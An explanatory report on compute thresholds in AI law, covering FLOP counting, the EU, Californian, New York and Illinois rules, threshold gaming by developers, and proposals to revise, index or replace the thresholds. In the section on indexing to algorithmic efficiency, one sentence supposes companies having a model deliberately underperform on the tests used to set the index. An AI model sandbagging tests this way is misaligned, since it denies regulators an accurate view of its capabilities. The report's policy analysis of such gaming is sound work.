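# Compute thresholds and quotas in AI governance: how fixed numbers hold up and how they are gamed

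## What compute thresholds and quotas measure

A compute threshold is an amount of computation above which the law treats an AI model, or the company behind it, differently. A compute quota limits how much computing power a company or country may have or use. Legislators use these numbers because engineers can count the arithmetic operations used to train an AI system, while nobody can directly measure how dangerous the system is.

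President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023 set a threshold of 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, identifies this as the first compute threshold used in practice. The European Union's AI Act of June 2024 set a threshold ten times lower, at 10^25. President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, but California, New York and Illinois have since enacted laws that use 10^26.

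### Counting operations

The unit in these laws is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. It is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or multiplication, on numbers stored in a form of scientific notation (12.345 as 12345 × 10^-3, for example). The AI Act, as quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, defines it as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". The American laws also count integer operations, which are arithmetic steps on whole numbers. Developers do nearly all their training in floating point, so for now the difference has little practical effect.

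A FLOP count is a total number of operations, whereas chip makers advertise their products' speed in FLOP per second. Pistillo and colleagues compare the total to the distance a car has travelled; the chip makers' figure would then be the car's speed. Specialists confuse the two. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by a Washington think tank, spells out FLOPs as "floating-point operations per second". If that were correct, the laws would regulate how fast a data centre runs, and a developer could comply by training more slowly. Under the actual laws, training more slowly doesn't help, because one thousand chips running for ten months perform the same amount of arithmetic as ten thousand running for one month.

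Where do the operations come from? A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Training software feeds the model text in small fragments, or tokens (a token is about three quarters of an English word), has it predict each next token, and adjusts the parameters so that later predictions are slightly better. For each token, every parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition on the way to the prediction, which makes 2 operations. Working backwards from the error, to find out which way to adjust each parameter, costs about 4 more. With N parameters and D training tokens, the total compute C is therefore roughly

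C = 6 × N × D

Take Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta released in July 2024. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so

C = 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is nearly four times the EU threshold of 10^25 and a little over a third of the American threshold of 10^26. A model of this size passes the EU threshold after training on about 4 trillion tokens and would need about 41 trillion to reach the American one.

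Multiplying the number of chips by their speed and by how long they ran also gives the total. An Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of that period, performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second in a large training run. A single H100 would need about 3,000 years to perform 3.8 × 10^25 operations, while 16,000 of them would need about ten weeks. Outsiders who do not know how much text a developer used can sometimes find out how many chips it had and how long they ran.

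The formula is a rule of thumb that leaves out some smaller terms. For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, N should count only those parameters. The formula also covers only the main training run, whereas the American legal totals include later stages such as fine-tuning (further training on narrower material) and reinforcement learning (further training that rewards good answers).

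Total training compute describes how a developer made a model, not how dangerous the model is. It interests legislators because more training compute has so far tended to go with better performance. Pistillo and colleagues base much of their case for thresholds on this correlation, but acknowledge that training compute does not precisely indicate how harmful a model may be. They want thresholds to select models for closer examination. A rule based on compute therefore relies on two inferences, from compute to capability and from capability to harm, and either can fail independently.

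### Thresholds, and two kinds of quota

A threshold triggers legal requirements but does not itself prohibit anything. A developer may train a model with 10^27 operations, provided it then meets the requirements for developers above the threshold. A quota is a limit, and exceeding it breaks the rule.

Some quotas cap the amount of computing power a company may have. A treaty might, for instance, limit each company to 100,000 H100-equivalents, the computing capacity of 100,000 H100 chips. Other quotas cap the share of a company's computing power that may go to a particular use. For example, a treaty could limit each company to spending half of its computing power on capabilities R&D, the research, experiments and training that make AI systems more capable.

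A company can meet a cap on the share of its compute used for capabilities R&D without reducing that R&D. Suppose it has 200,000 H100-equivalents and uses 120,000 of them, or 60 per cent, for capabilities R&D. To meet a 50 per cent cap, it could move 20,000 to other work, or it could leave its R&D unchanged and buy another 40,000 for serving customers, since 120,000 is half of 240,000. A cap of 100,000 on the amount used for R&D would rule out the second option.

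The evidence an inspector needs differs as well. For a threshold it is the training total of one model. For a cap on the amount of hardware a company owns it is a count of chips. For a cap on a share, the inspector has to know how many chips there are and also what each of them is doing, and somebody has to have decided beforehand which kinds of work belong under which heading. (Export limits on chips are a further relative. Many of them set figures for the performance of the chip itself, whatever its buyer does with it.)

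### The rules as they stand in December 2026

The compute numbers in the EU and state laws are all thresholds. The EU's higher threshold, set in Article 51 of the AI Act, is still the original 10^25 in the text consolidated on 27 July 2026, which appears on the European Commission's *Article 51* page. That month's amendments did not change the figure. The list of amendments in the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) has no entries between Article 50 and Article 56.

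The Act places a general-purpose model in its systemic-risk class if the model has "high impact capabilities", and it presumes that any model above 10^25 has them. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that a provider may contest the presumption with evidence about what its model can do. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel.

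The EU's lower figure, 10^23, comes from the Commission's guidelines rather than the Act, and is used as an indicator of whether a model counts as general-purpose. According to CSIS's summary, the duties at that level are technical documentation and a copyright policy, while the heavier ones (model evaluation, risk assessment and mitigation, incident reporting, and cybersecurity) begin at 10^25.

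The three American laws define a frontier model in almost the same words, as a foundation model (one trained on broad data for general use) whose training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The definition appears in the enacted Californian text, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), in the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. All three laws address "catastrophic risk", meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a think-tank report from late October, names the same three states.

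Each state then adds a second threshold, based on revenue. A frontier developer whose revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year is a "large frontier developer" and has more obligations. New York's original Act defined a large developer by compute, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes how the amendment replaced that definition with California's revenue test.

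| Rule | Compute line | Status in December 2026 | Duties above the compute line | Further duties above $500 million revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10^23 (indicator, in guidelines) | Applies | Technical documentation; copyright policy | No revenue line |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25 (presumption, open to challenge) | Applies | In addition: model evaluation; risk assessment and mitigation; incident reporting; cybersecurity | No revenue line |
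| California SB 53 | 10^26 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Transparency report with each new frontier model; incident reports within 15 days | Published safety framework; summaries of risk assessments, including regular ones on internal use |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027 | Transparency report; incident reports within 72 hours | As in California, plus a disclosure statement and a share of the regulator's costs |
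| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027 | Transparency report; incident reports within 72 hours | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit; framework and audit start in 2028 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | History: revoked 20 January 2025 | Reports to the federal government | No revenue line |

As of December 2026, only the EU and California have duties that already apply. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* page still lists 1 January 2027 as the article's effective date. The Illinois dates come from *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), the law firm Skadden's summary of the final text.

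Under California's SB 53, a start-up with no revenue that trains a model above the 10^26 compute threshold must still publish a transparency report and report serious incidents. CSIS wrongly describes the law as covering only models whose developer had at least $500 million in revenue. That revenue threshold determines who must have a safety framework and, to a large extent, who can be fined. California's penalty of up to $1 million per violation falls on "large frontier developers", those above both thresholds, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). New York and Illinois direct their main penalties, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, at the same group.

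New York and Illinois also come closer than California to requiring a licence. From January 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without a current disclosure statement on file. This requirement is not hard to meet, because the statement mostly identifies the company and its contacts.

### Goodhart's law, gaming and drift

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, remarked that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities use it for control. His remark, which was about British monetary policy, is now known as Goodhart's law and usually says that a measure becomes less reliable once somebody uses it as a target.

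The link between training compute and capability comes from years when developers used more compute to get better models and had no reason to care about 10^25 or 10^26 operations in particular. Once a legislature attaches duties to one of those figures, some developers may look for ways to improve capability without adding to the compute that is counted. The old relation between compute and capability would then understate what models just below the threshold can do.

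Gaming means changing the measured figure because of the rule, without changing what the rule is meant to limit. For example, a developer planning a training run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations might cut it to 9 × 10^25 to stay under the American threshold, then recover the lost performance by distillation, which means training its model on the outputs of a stronger one. This lowers the reported figure but leaves the model as capable as the one originally planned.

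A number can also lose its meaning through drift, as the technology advances, even if no one reacts to the number. In *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the law firm Crowell puts the number of models above 10^26 at a handful today and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. If those projections are anywhere near right, a threshold that once singled out a few exceptional models will cover many ordinary ones, even if no developer changes its plans because of the law.

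The EU's compute threshold may already capture more than the most advanced models. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes 10^25 operations as an initial threshold for capturing the most advanced models, and notes that the models in this group may change. CSIS reports that, as of May 2026, the research group Epoch AI tracked three models above 10^26 and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. That puts about eighteen models above the EU threshold, and Epoch's list can include only models whose compute outsiders can estimate. A fixed threshold can also miss capable models. As algorithms become more efficient, developers need less compute for the same capability, so a model that would once have required 10^26 operations can fall below a threshold set at that level.

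Gaming and drift need different remedies. A legislature can correct drift by revising the figure, and most of these laws provide a procedure for review or amendment. Revision does much less against gaming, because a developer can aim below the new figure as easily as below the old one. The remedy for gaming has to be a better definition of what counts, or a different measure.

Deliberate avoidance is hard to identify from a single case. The developer of a model at 9 × 10^25 may have stopped there to avoid the duties, or because it ran out of money or data, or had no reason to continue. Stronger evidence of avoidance would be a document that records the motive, or a cluster of models just under the threshold with a gap just above it.

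### Why a sharp line is a reason to stop short

One would predict such a cluster because these rules create what economists call a notch, a point at which obligations jump all at once. In California, a model trained with exactly 10^26 operations is not a frontier model, but one more operation would make it one and trigger the whole set of duties.

The English window tax is the standard illustration. The 1747 rates exempted houses with nine windows but charged sixpence per window on houses with ten, so the tenth window cost its owner five shillings a year. Owners bricked up windows, and surviving tax records show houses bunched at nine.

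The developer's version of the sum is short. Let T be the line, F the cost of the duties above it, and V(C) what a model trained with compute C is worth to its developer. A developer that would ideally use some larger amount C* does better to stop at T whenever

V(C*) − V(T) < F

A developer slightly over a threshold loses little by cutting its compute to the limit, because a little less compute makes a model only a little worse. Suppose a model's error falls in proportion to C^-0.05, where C is training compute and the exponent is about the size that early research on language models found. Cutting a run from 1.1 × 10^26 to 10^26 then raises the error by about half of one per cent. Few customers would notice, and avoiding even modest duties might be worth the loss. A developer that wants 5 × 10^26 would have to give up four fifths of its compute and accept an error about 8 per cent higher.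 A sharp threshold therefore mainly encourages cuts by developers whose plans would put them slightly over it.

The strength of the temptation depends on F, which varies a good deal across the table. F is low for a small company in California. The basic transparency report lists a website address, contact details, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. Nobody would weaken a model to avoid reporting this, although the duty to report incidents is somewhat more burdensome. A large developer must also have a safety framework, but if it has already trained one frontier model, it needs a framework anyway, and keeping the next model below 10^26 avoids only the duties specific to that model.

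Requirements increase more sharply at the EU's 10^25 threshold, which adds evaluation, mitigation, incident reporting and security to documentation and a copyright policy. Staying below the threshold is a less certain way to avoid the added requirements, because the Commission can designate a capable model as subject to them whatever its compute. The American definitions give regulators no such discretion, so a model below 10^26 is not a frontier model.

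Legislators draw sharp lines, despite the incentive to stay under them, because developers need to know where they stand before they start. Pinsent Masons points to the AI Act's recitals, which reason that training takes considerable planning, so providers should know before development is complete that they will pass the threshold. California's statute instructs the officials who review its definitions each year to favour tests that a developer can apply before training begins and that an outsider can verify. But knowing in advance also lets a developer whose planned run would take 1.05 × 10^26 operations work out how much to cut.

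## The case for keeping a compute number and revising it

Heim and Koessler give the fullest defence of compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), written at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute in Oxford. They argue that training compute is currently the most suitable measure for finding the general-purpose models that regulators should examine more closely, though they also call it "a very crude proxy for risk".

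Heim and Koessler's argument starts from scaling laws, the observed pattern that a model's prediction error falls as its developer uses more compute in training. Lower error tends to go with better performance on practical tasks. A more capable model can do more damage because people can misuse it for more things and more people will come to rely on it. Each of these relationships is only approximate. Some abilities seem to appear in jumps, and larger models have done worse than smaller ones on a few tasks. Heim and Koessler accept that training compute would become less useful to regulators if the scaling laws stopped holding, though they expected any such change to be gradual.

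Their other arguments are practical. A developer can calculate the total training compute with little effort before training starts, so a regulator can require precautions during training, such as protecting the model against theft. Capability tests come too late for that because, as Belfield points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), governments often learn what a model can do only after its developer has trained or even released it. Outsiders can also check the compute total. A cloud company that rents out chips can do so from its own records, without seeing the training data or the model's design.

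Heim and Koessler also consider compute hard to game, because a developer that uses less of it with the same methods gets a weaker model. This is a good argument about large cuts in compute, but not about the small cuts that a developer slightly over the threshold would be tempted to make. It also doesn't cover a change of methods, such as distillation.

Finally, using more compute costs more money, so a high threshold spares small developers. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^25 operations cost about $7 million and 10^26 about $70 million, on the optimistic assumption that an H100 rents for $1.80 an hour. At the same rent and a working speed of 4 × 10^14 operations a second, 10^26 operations would cost about $125 million. At either price, few start-ups will cross the 10^26 threshold by accident. But this protection weakens as compute gets cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite research finding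 that the computation a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubled every 2.1 years.

### A first filter

Heim and Koessler argue that the threshold should serve only as an initial filter. A crude measure can justify duties that are light and easy to reverse, but heavier duties need a measure that tracks risk more closely. A developer planning a run of 2 × 10^26 operations would notify the regulator, secure the model during training and test it for dangerous abilities. The test results would then determine which safeguards it must add, or whether it may drop precautions already in place. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise argues that compute thresholds should not be a direct input to high-stakes decisions.

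By this standard, Heim and Koessler approve of most of the EU's design, especially the provider's right to contest the presumption of systemic risk. They are less comfortable with the duties to mitigate risk and secure the model, which go beyond what a filter should trigger unless the accompanying code of practice ties them to test results. They also think most AI rules should ignore compute, since a small hiring model, for example, can discriminate as badly as a large one.

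In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a Californian bill with a 10^26 threshold. He had asked whether regulators should evaluate a system's actual risks regardless of the computation behind it. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, published the next month by the AI-policy publication Transformer, replies that somebody still has to choose which systems to evaluate. Without a threshold, it argues, every developer would have to test every new model for dangerous capabilities. The tests are slow and expensive, so the burden would fall hardest on start-ups, and thousands of tests would be run on models that nobody had reason to fear.

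This is a strong objection to testing every model, but a weaker one to replacing compute with another filter that is easy to apply. Transformer rejects the number of users and a model's demonstrated impact as filters because they track performance less well than compute does and regulators can measure them only after release. It does not discuss the developer's revenue, which a company knows before it trains a model.

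The defenders also disagree about what to count. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run, because fine-tuning usually took about 1 per cent as much compute and developers repeat it too often for regulators to keep measuring it. They acknowledge that later improvements can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. A Transformer article written just after OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, suggests that regulators could count reinforcement learning or even inference. Heim and Koessler's reason for leaving out later training holds only while that training uses little compute.

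### Is any number arbitrary?

Risk rises gradually, but a legal duty has to begin somewhere, so any threshold will treat some nearly identical cases differently. A model trained with slightly more than 10^26 operations is about as risky as one trained with slightly fewer, and most numbers in law have the same limitation. The US Fair Labor Standards Act covers businesses as enterprises if they have at least $500,000 in yearly revenue. The Federal Reserve supervises banks more strictly if they have at least $250 billion in assets, although a bank with $249 billion poses nearly the same risk. The EU's Digital Services Act places extra duties on platforms with 45 million monthly users in the Union.

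This reply justifies having a number, but not basing it on compute. American law limits lead in the accessible parts of children's products to 100 parts per million, but lead is itself poisonous, whereas a floating-point operation is harmless in itself. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Sara Hooker's criticism that the relation between compute and risk is uncertain and changing quickly, and the bank example doesn't address it. Heim and Koessler offer a closer parallel. In its ecological assessments, the US Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and it studies the risk in detail only if it does.

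### Up or down?

The defenders agree that the number must change over time, but some want to raise it and others to lower it. Belfield describes 10^26 as a threshold that should rise so that it affects only a small number of frontier systems. Transformer would set the threshold just above existing models, test the next generation, and raise it again if the tests found nothing dangerous. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments must lower the threshold once developers can train catastrophically dangerous models with less compute.

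Some proposals would raise the threshold over time and others would lower it, because they address different risks. If the concern is abilities that no model has yet shown, the regulator needs to watch the largest models, so the threshold should rise as those models grow. If the concern is a known ability, such as helping to design a pathogen, the regulator needs to find every model that has it. Developers will need less and less compute to produce such models, so the threshold should fall.

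Heim and Koessler note that lowering the threshold as algorithms improve would keep it at the same level of capability, but would also bring start-ups and academics under it. They add that risk depends on more than capability. If society gets better at defending itself against, say, AI-assisted hacking, the threshold can fall more slowly than efficiency alone would suggest, or even rise. They also criticize the AI Act for citing "increased hardware efficiency" as a reason for the European Commission to revise the threshold, because cheaper computation lets more people afford a model trained with 10^25 FLOP without making that model more dangerous.

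### Reviewing the number on a schedule

The simplest design leaves the judgement to officials. The legislature sets an initial figure, names who may change it and sets a deadline for them to review it. Executive Order 14110 gave the job to the Secretary of Commerce, who was to update the figure "as needed on a regular basis". The AI Act gives it to the Commission, which can amend the threshold by delegated act. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends this model because the Commission can act without full parliamentary approval.

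In an article published by the Institute for Law and AI, Pistillo and colleagues write that Congress could authorise American agencies to issue a new figure immediately and take public comments afterwards, because the normal process of taking comments first is slow. They also think Congress should set an interval for reviewing the figure, since a survey of federal agencies found them more likely to carry out reviews when the law required them "at least every X years". They don't know what interval is best. Heim and Koessler suggest looking at the figure at least every couple of months, far more often than California's yearly review.

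The reviewer needs to know how much compute recent models took, what those models did in tests, how fast algorithms and chips are improving, and how many developers a new threshold would cover. AI companies hold much of this information, which gives them their main opportunity to game the revision. A company that wants a higher threshold can share the test results that make its models look harmless and withhold the rest. It can also finish a training run in June if it expects the threshold to drop in July. Changing the threshold without notice would prevent such timing, but developers would lose the advance knowledge that is one of the main attractions of a compute threshold.

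### Indexing the number to algorithmic efficiency

A legislature could instead adopt a formula. Pistillo and colleagues describe a threshold in "effective compute", which adjusts a training total for improvements in algorithms since a base year, much as economists adjust prices for inflation. If algorithms let developers reach the same performance with E times less compute each year, and the threshold starts at T₀, then after t years it stands at

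T(t) = T₀ / E^t

Suppose the threshold is 10^26 on 1 January 2026 and E stays constant. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses an estimate of about 3 for E, while *The Closing Window* reports estimates from 3 to 60. The middle row below is only an illustration.

| Assumed yearly gain (E) | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 | January 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
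| 3 | 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 10 | 10^26 | 10^25 | 10^24 | 10^23 |
| 60 | 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 4.6 × 10^20 |

Suppose a developer trains a model with 2 × 10^25 operations in January 2028. If E is 3, two years of progress make each operation worth 9 operations from 2026, so the model has 1.8 × 10^26 operations of 2026-level effective compute and the law covers it. If E is 2, the multiplier is only 4, the effective total is 8 × 10^25, and the law does not cover it. Whoever calculates E therefore decides whether the law covers the model, and published estimates of E are much further apart than 2 and 3.

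The index also removes the protection for small developers. If 10^26 operations cost $125 million, a run at the 2029 threshold in the top row would cost under $5 million, and a run at the 2028 threshold in the bottom row would cost about $35,000. SB 1047 protected small developers by covering a model trained above 10^26 operations only if the compute cost more than $100 million. Combining that floor with a falling threshold would make the index ineffective, because a run near 10^25 operations costs far less than $100 million. No index would help if a single consumer chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, because governing AI through compute would then probably become infeasible, according to *The Closing Window*.

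A statistical office or standards body would have to calculate E by comparing older and newer models that perform equally well, and the result would depend on how it measured performance. Prediction error improves smoothly with compute but indicates little about danger, whereas scores on practical tests indicate more but sometimes jump. The result also depends on whether testers measure a model before or after fine-tuning, and on how they prompt it. Heim and Koessler concluded in 2024 that regulators should not yet use effective compute, although it suits companies that have the necessary data about their own models.

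Those companies would have reasons to keep the official E low. They could leave their best methods unpublished, or have a model deliberately underperform on the tests used to calculate the index. Even if E accurately reflected the average, a developer whose algorithms are well ahead of the field could stay under the threshold with a model more capable than the legislature meant to exempt.

### Setting the line relative to the largest run

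The remaining design ties the threshold to the most compute anyone has used so far. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, call this a frontier-connected threshold. In their example, a regulator finds the largest existing model at the start of a three-month period. Any model trained during that period falls under the rules if it uses at least a tenth as much training compute. If the largest model on 1 January had used 5 × 10^26 operations, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25 until the end of March, when the regulator would check again.

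The attraction of a moving threshold is a steady workload. Kumar and Manning forecast that it would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with a 90 per cent range of 6 to 35. For a threshold fixed at 10^26, they forecast a median total of 81 models by the end of 2028. Subtracting each year's median total from the next gives about 17 new models in 2026, 23 in 2027 and 34 in 2028.

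Much of the steadiness comes from Kumar and Manning's assumption that developers will keep dividing their compute between the largest models and smaller ones in roughly the same proportions as in 2017 to 2023. Fixed proportions produce a fairly constant count. The actual number of models within a factor of ten of the largest was 7 in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023. The forecast for the fixed threshold may also be too high. Its range for the end of 2025 was 3 to 11 models above 10^26, and CSIS reported an incomplete count of three for May 2026.

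In principle, a relative threshold needs little judgement and only one piece of data, the size of the largest training run. Developers often don't publish that figure, so the regulator would need the power to demand it. Someone must also decide whether to count training runs abroad and unreleased models.

The company with the largest training run can raise the threshold for everyone. If it trains a model with 3 × 10^27 operations, the threshold in the example rises from 5 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^26, and the rules no longer cover new models between those figures, including the company's own smaller ones. Nobody would spend billions of dollars on a training run just to raise the threshold, but a company already planning the run would get this benefit at no extra cost. Overstating the compute of an existing run would have the same effect at almost no cost.

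Even without gaming, a relative threshold stops covering new models at a given level of compute once somebody trains a much larger one, whether or not those models are dangerous. Kumar and Manning note that its merits depend on whether risk comes from a model's absolute compute or from its position relative to the frontier. The AI Act suggests the latter, since it defines "high impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Heim and Koessler infer that the EU's 10^25 threshold should move with the frontier. But they would let officials adjust even an automatic threshold as they learn which models are risky, and those officials would face the same lobbying as officials who review a fixed number.

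## The case for measuring capability instead

A compute threshold measures how much arithmetic went into a model, even if the number is revised every year. Critics would rather measure what the model can do. In 2024, Sara Hooker, who then led a research lab at the AI company Cohere, made the first detailed case for this view in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. She argues that the relation between compute and risk is uncertain and changing quickly, so a number written into law will probably miss the models that matter.

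### Why a fixed number may miss what matters

Hooker starts with small models that beat much larger ones. Falcon 180B, with 180 billion parameters, does clearly worse than Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion. She also looks at the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models. Among models with at most 13 billion parameters, the best daily scores rose from an average of about 39 per cent to about 77 per cent within two years.

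These comparisons somewhat overstate her case, because they count parameters whereas the laws count operations. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developer used about 3.5 trillion. The formula C = 6 × N × D then gives roughly 7 × 10^23 operations for Llama and 3.8 × 10^24 for Falcon, so a 22-fold difference in parameters shrinks to a fivefold difference in compute. But Llama was still the better model, and a threshold at 10^24 would have covered only Falcon.

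Hooker attributes such results to better data, better training methods and new model designs. Many of the improvements add little to training compute. A developer can let a finished model reason for longer, search documents or use software tools, which use compute only when the model runs. Some models can also read whole books at once. Hooker points out that a user could give such a model sensitive biological data that its developer never trained it on, and training compute would then be a poor measure of the danger.

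Hooker also argues that legislators cannot reliably use scaling laws to predict how much compute a model needs before it can, say, help design a pathogen. The laws on which Heim and Koessler rely describe a model's error in predicting text. Some practical abilities, such as writing code, do improve smoothly with compute, but others improve erratically, and researchers often fit these laws to fewer than 100 models. She adds that neither Executive Order 14110 nor the AI Act explained its choice of threshold (10^26 and 10^25, respectively).

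Executive Order 14110 also had a lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as protein sequences. The model xTrimoPGLM exceeded it sixfold, yet Hooker saw no sign that it was markedly more dangerous than earlier models. A developer could also avoid the lower threshold by keeping biological sequences to less than half of a model's training data. Galactica, a Meta model for scientific text, could handle such sequences although it was not trained mainly on them.

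Hooker accepts some fixed numbers in law. Limits on drivers' blood alcohol and medical cut-offs for birth weight have lasted because the quantities behind them hardly change from year to year. For AI she prefers a threshold that adjusts automatically, like the EU's poverty line, which is set at 60 per cent of median income. Regulators would rank models on an index of several measures and examine the top 5 to 10 per cent. Compute could remain one of the measures, provided the rules said exactly how to count it.

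A percentile fixes the share of models that regulators examine, but the number still depends on what counts as a model. The top 5 per cent of 200 models is 10. If the count included every fine-tuned variant and reached 2,000, regulators would have to examine 100. They would also need a score for every model before they could rank any, so Transformer's objection to testing everything would still apply.

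One of Hooker's examples also counts against capability measures. She compares two models trained with equal compute, only one of which has had safety training, and notes that a compute threshold doesn't distinguish them. A test of what the models can do with their safeguards removed might not distinguish them either. Capability is a closer measure of risk than compute, but someone still has to assess the safeguards.

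Governor Newsom made a similar argument when he vetoed SB 1047, two months after Hooker's essay appeared. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he warned that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so. He also complained that the bill ignored whether anyone used a system in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data. A capability test wouldn't answer that second complaint, which is about use. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which kept the 10^26 threshold but attached lighter duties to it.

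### The EU's power to designate a model

Capability is already the legal test in the EU, since passing 10^25 operations only creates a presumption of high impact capabilities. Under Article 51, evaluators must assess those capabilities with suitable technical tools, including benchmarks. Read literally, the Act therefore covers a model trained with 8 × 10^24 operations if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models. Under Article 52, its provider would have to notify the Commission within two weeks. But Article 51 doesn't specify a benchmark or passing score, so the compute figure is the only number a provider can check its model against. The Commission may add benchmarks by delegated act.

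The Commission itself can also designate a model, using the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. These include the number of parameters, the size of the data set, the training compute and the types of input and output, according to Paul Weiss' *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations*, a law firm's summary. A recital reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V* adds the number of business and end users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. Officials weigh these criteria together, and no single score triggers a designation.

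Several of these criteria measure something other than capability. Article 51 lets the European Commission act on a model's "capabilities or an impact", so a model with modest abilities but very many users might qualify. Other criteria address Hooker's complaint that training compute doesn't reflect what happens after training. In preliminary guidance on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, the Commission says that autonomy or tool use can be decisive.

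The 10^25 threshold mainly determines who has the burden of proof. For a model above it, the provider must show that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk, and the model stays in the class if the Commission rejects the argument. For a model below it, the Commission must make the case for including it. A provider whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new reasons.

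The Commission may never have designated a model below 10^25. The Act requires it to publish a list of systemic-risk models, subject to the protection of trade secrets, so a designation should eventually become public. Arab 48's news report *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (11 October 2026) describes the Commission reviewing answers from more than 30 companies about their safety and security measures, but mentions no designation.

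The Commission has had little time and few people for this work. Its power to fine providers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. Shortly before then, *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* (The Brussels Times) reported that the scientific panel of 60 experts had held its first meeting. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Proving that a model below the threshold matches the best ones requires testing, and a small unit is likely to spend most of its time on models already above the threshold.

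### A classified test of hacking ability

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), uses a capability test and no compute figure. It gave federal agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to develop a classified process for benchmarking the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency decides, after consulting other officials, what result makes a model a "covered frontier model".

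A developer can ask the government to assess a model under development. If the model qualifies, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may work with the government to choose those partners. All of this is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence or approval before release.

Keeping the test secret makes it harder for a developer to aim just below the threshold, as it can with a threshold of 10^26 operations. The developer also can't work out beforehand whether its model will qualify unless officials share their assessments, which the order allows.

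Developers may have little reason to avoid the label, since it could bring them customers as well as scrutiny. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as treating AI both as a strategic asset and as a means of attack. Under the order, officials are to help critical services, such as rural hospitals and community banks, get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. The order is therefore a poor guide to how developers would behave if a secret test led to expensive duties. It also covers only the danger of hacking, so a model that excelled only at designing pathogens would not qualify.

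### Distance from the best models

A regulator could also define the frontier by how far a model lags behind the leaders. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors inspect the companies that build frontier AI. Brundage and colleagues count a general-purpose model or system as frontier if it does at least as well on a wide range of capability tests as the best systems did a year earlier. They chose capability over compute or spending because it is more directly related to risk. Their definition covers systems as well as models, so the tools and software around a model count too.

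Suppose the best score on these benchmarks was 60 in January 2026 and 80 in January 2027. In January 2027, a system that scores 75 is at the frontier, because the minimum is the best score from a year earlier, 60. In January 2028 the minimum rises to 80, even if progress has slowed and the best score is only 82. The system that scores 75 is then no longer at the frontier, although it is as capable as before.

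Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this problem, noting that a slowdown in general capability would leave very few systems within the definition and that faster progress would have the opposite effect. Kumar and Manning's relative compute threshold has a similar weakness, since a model can leave either category because of what other developers do. That may be acceptable for duties meant to find new and poorly understood abilities, but it would be a mistake for an ability already known to be dangerous, because a model that can help make a weapon remains dangerous after better models appear.

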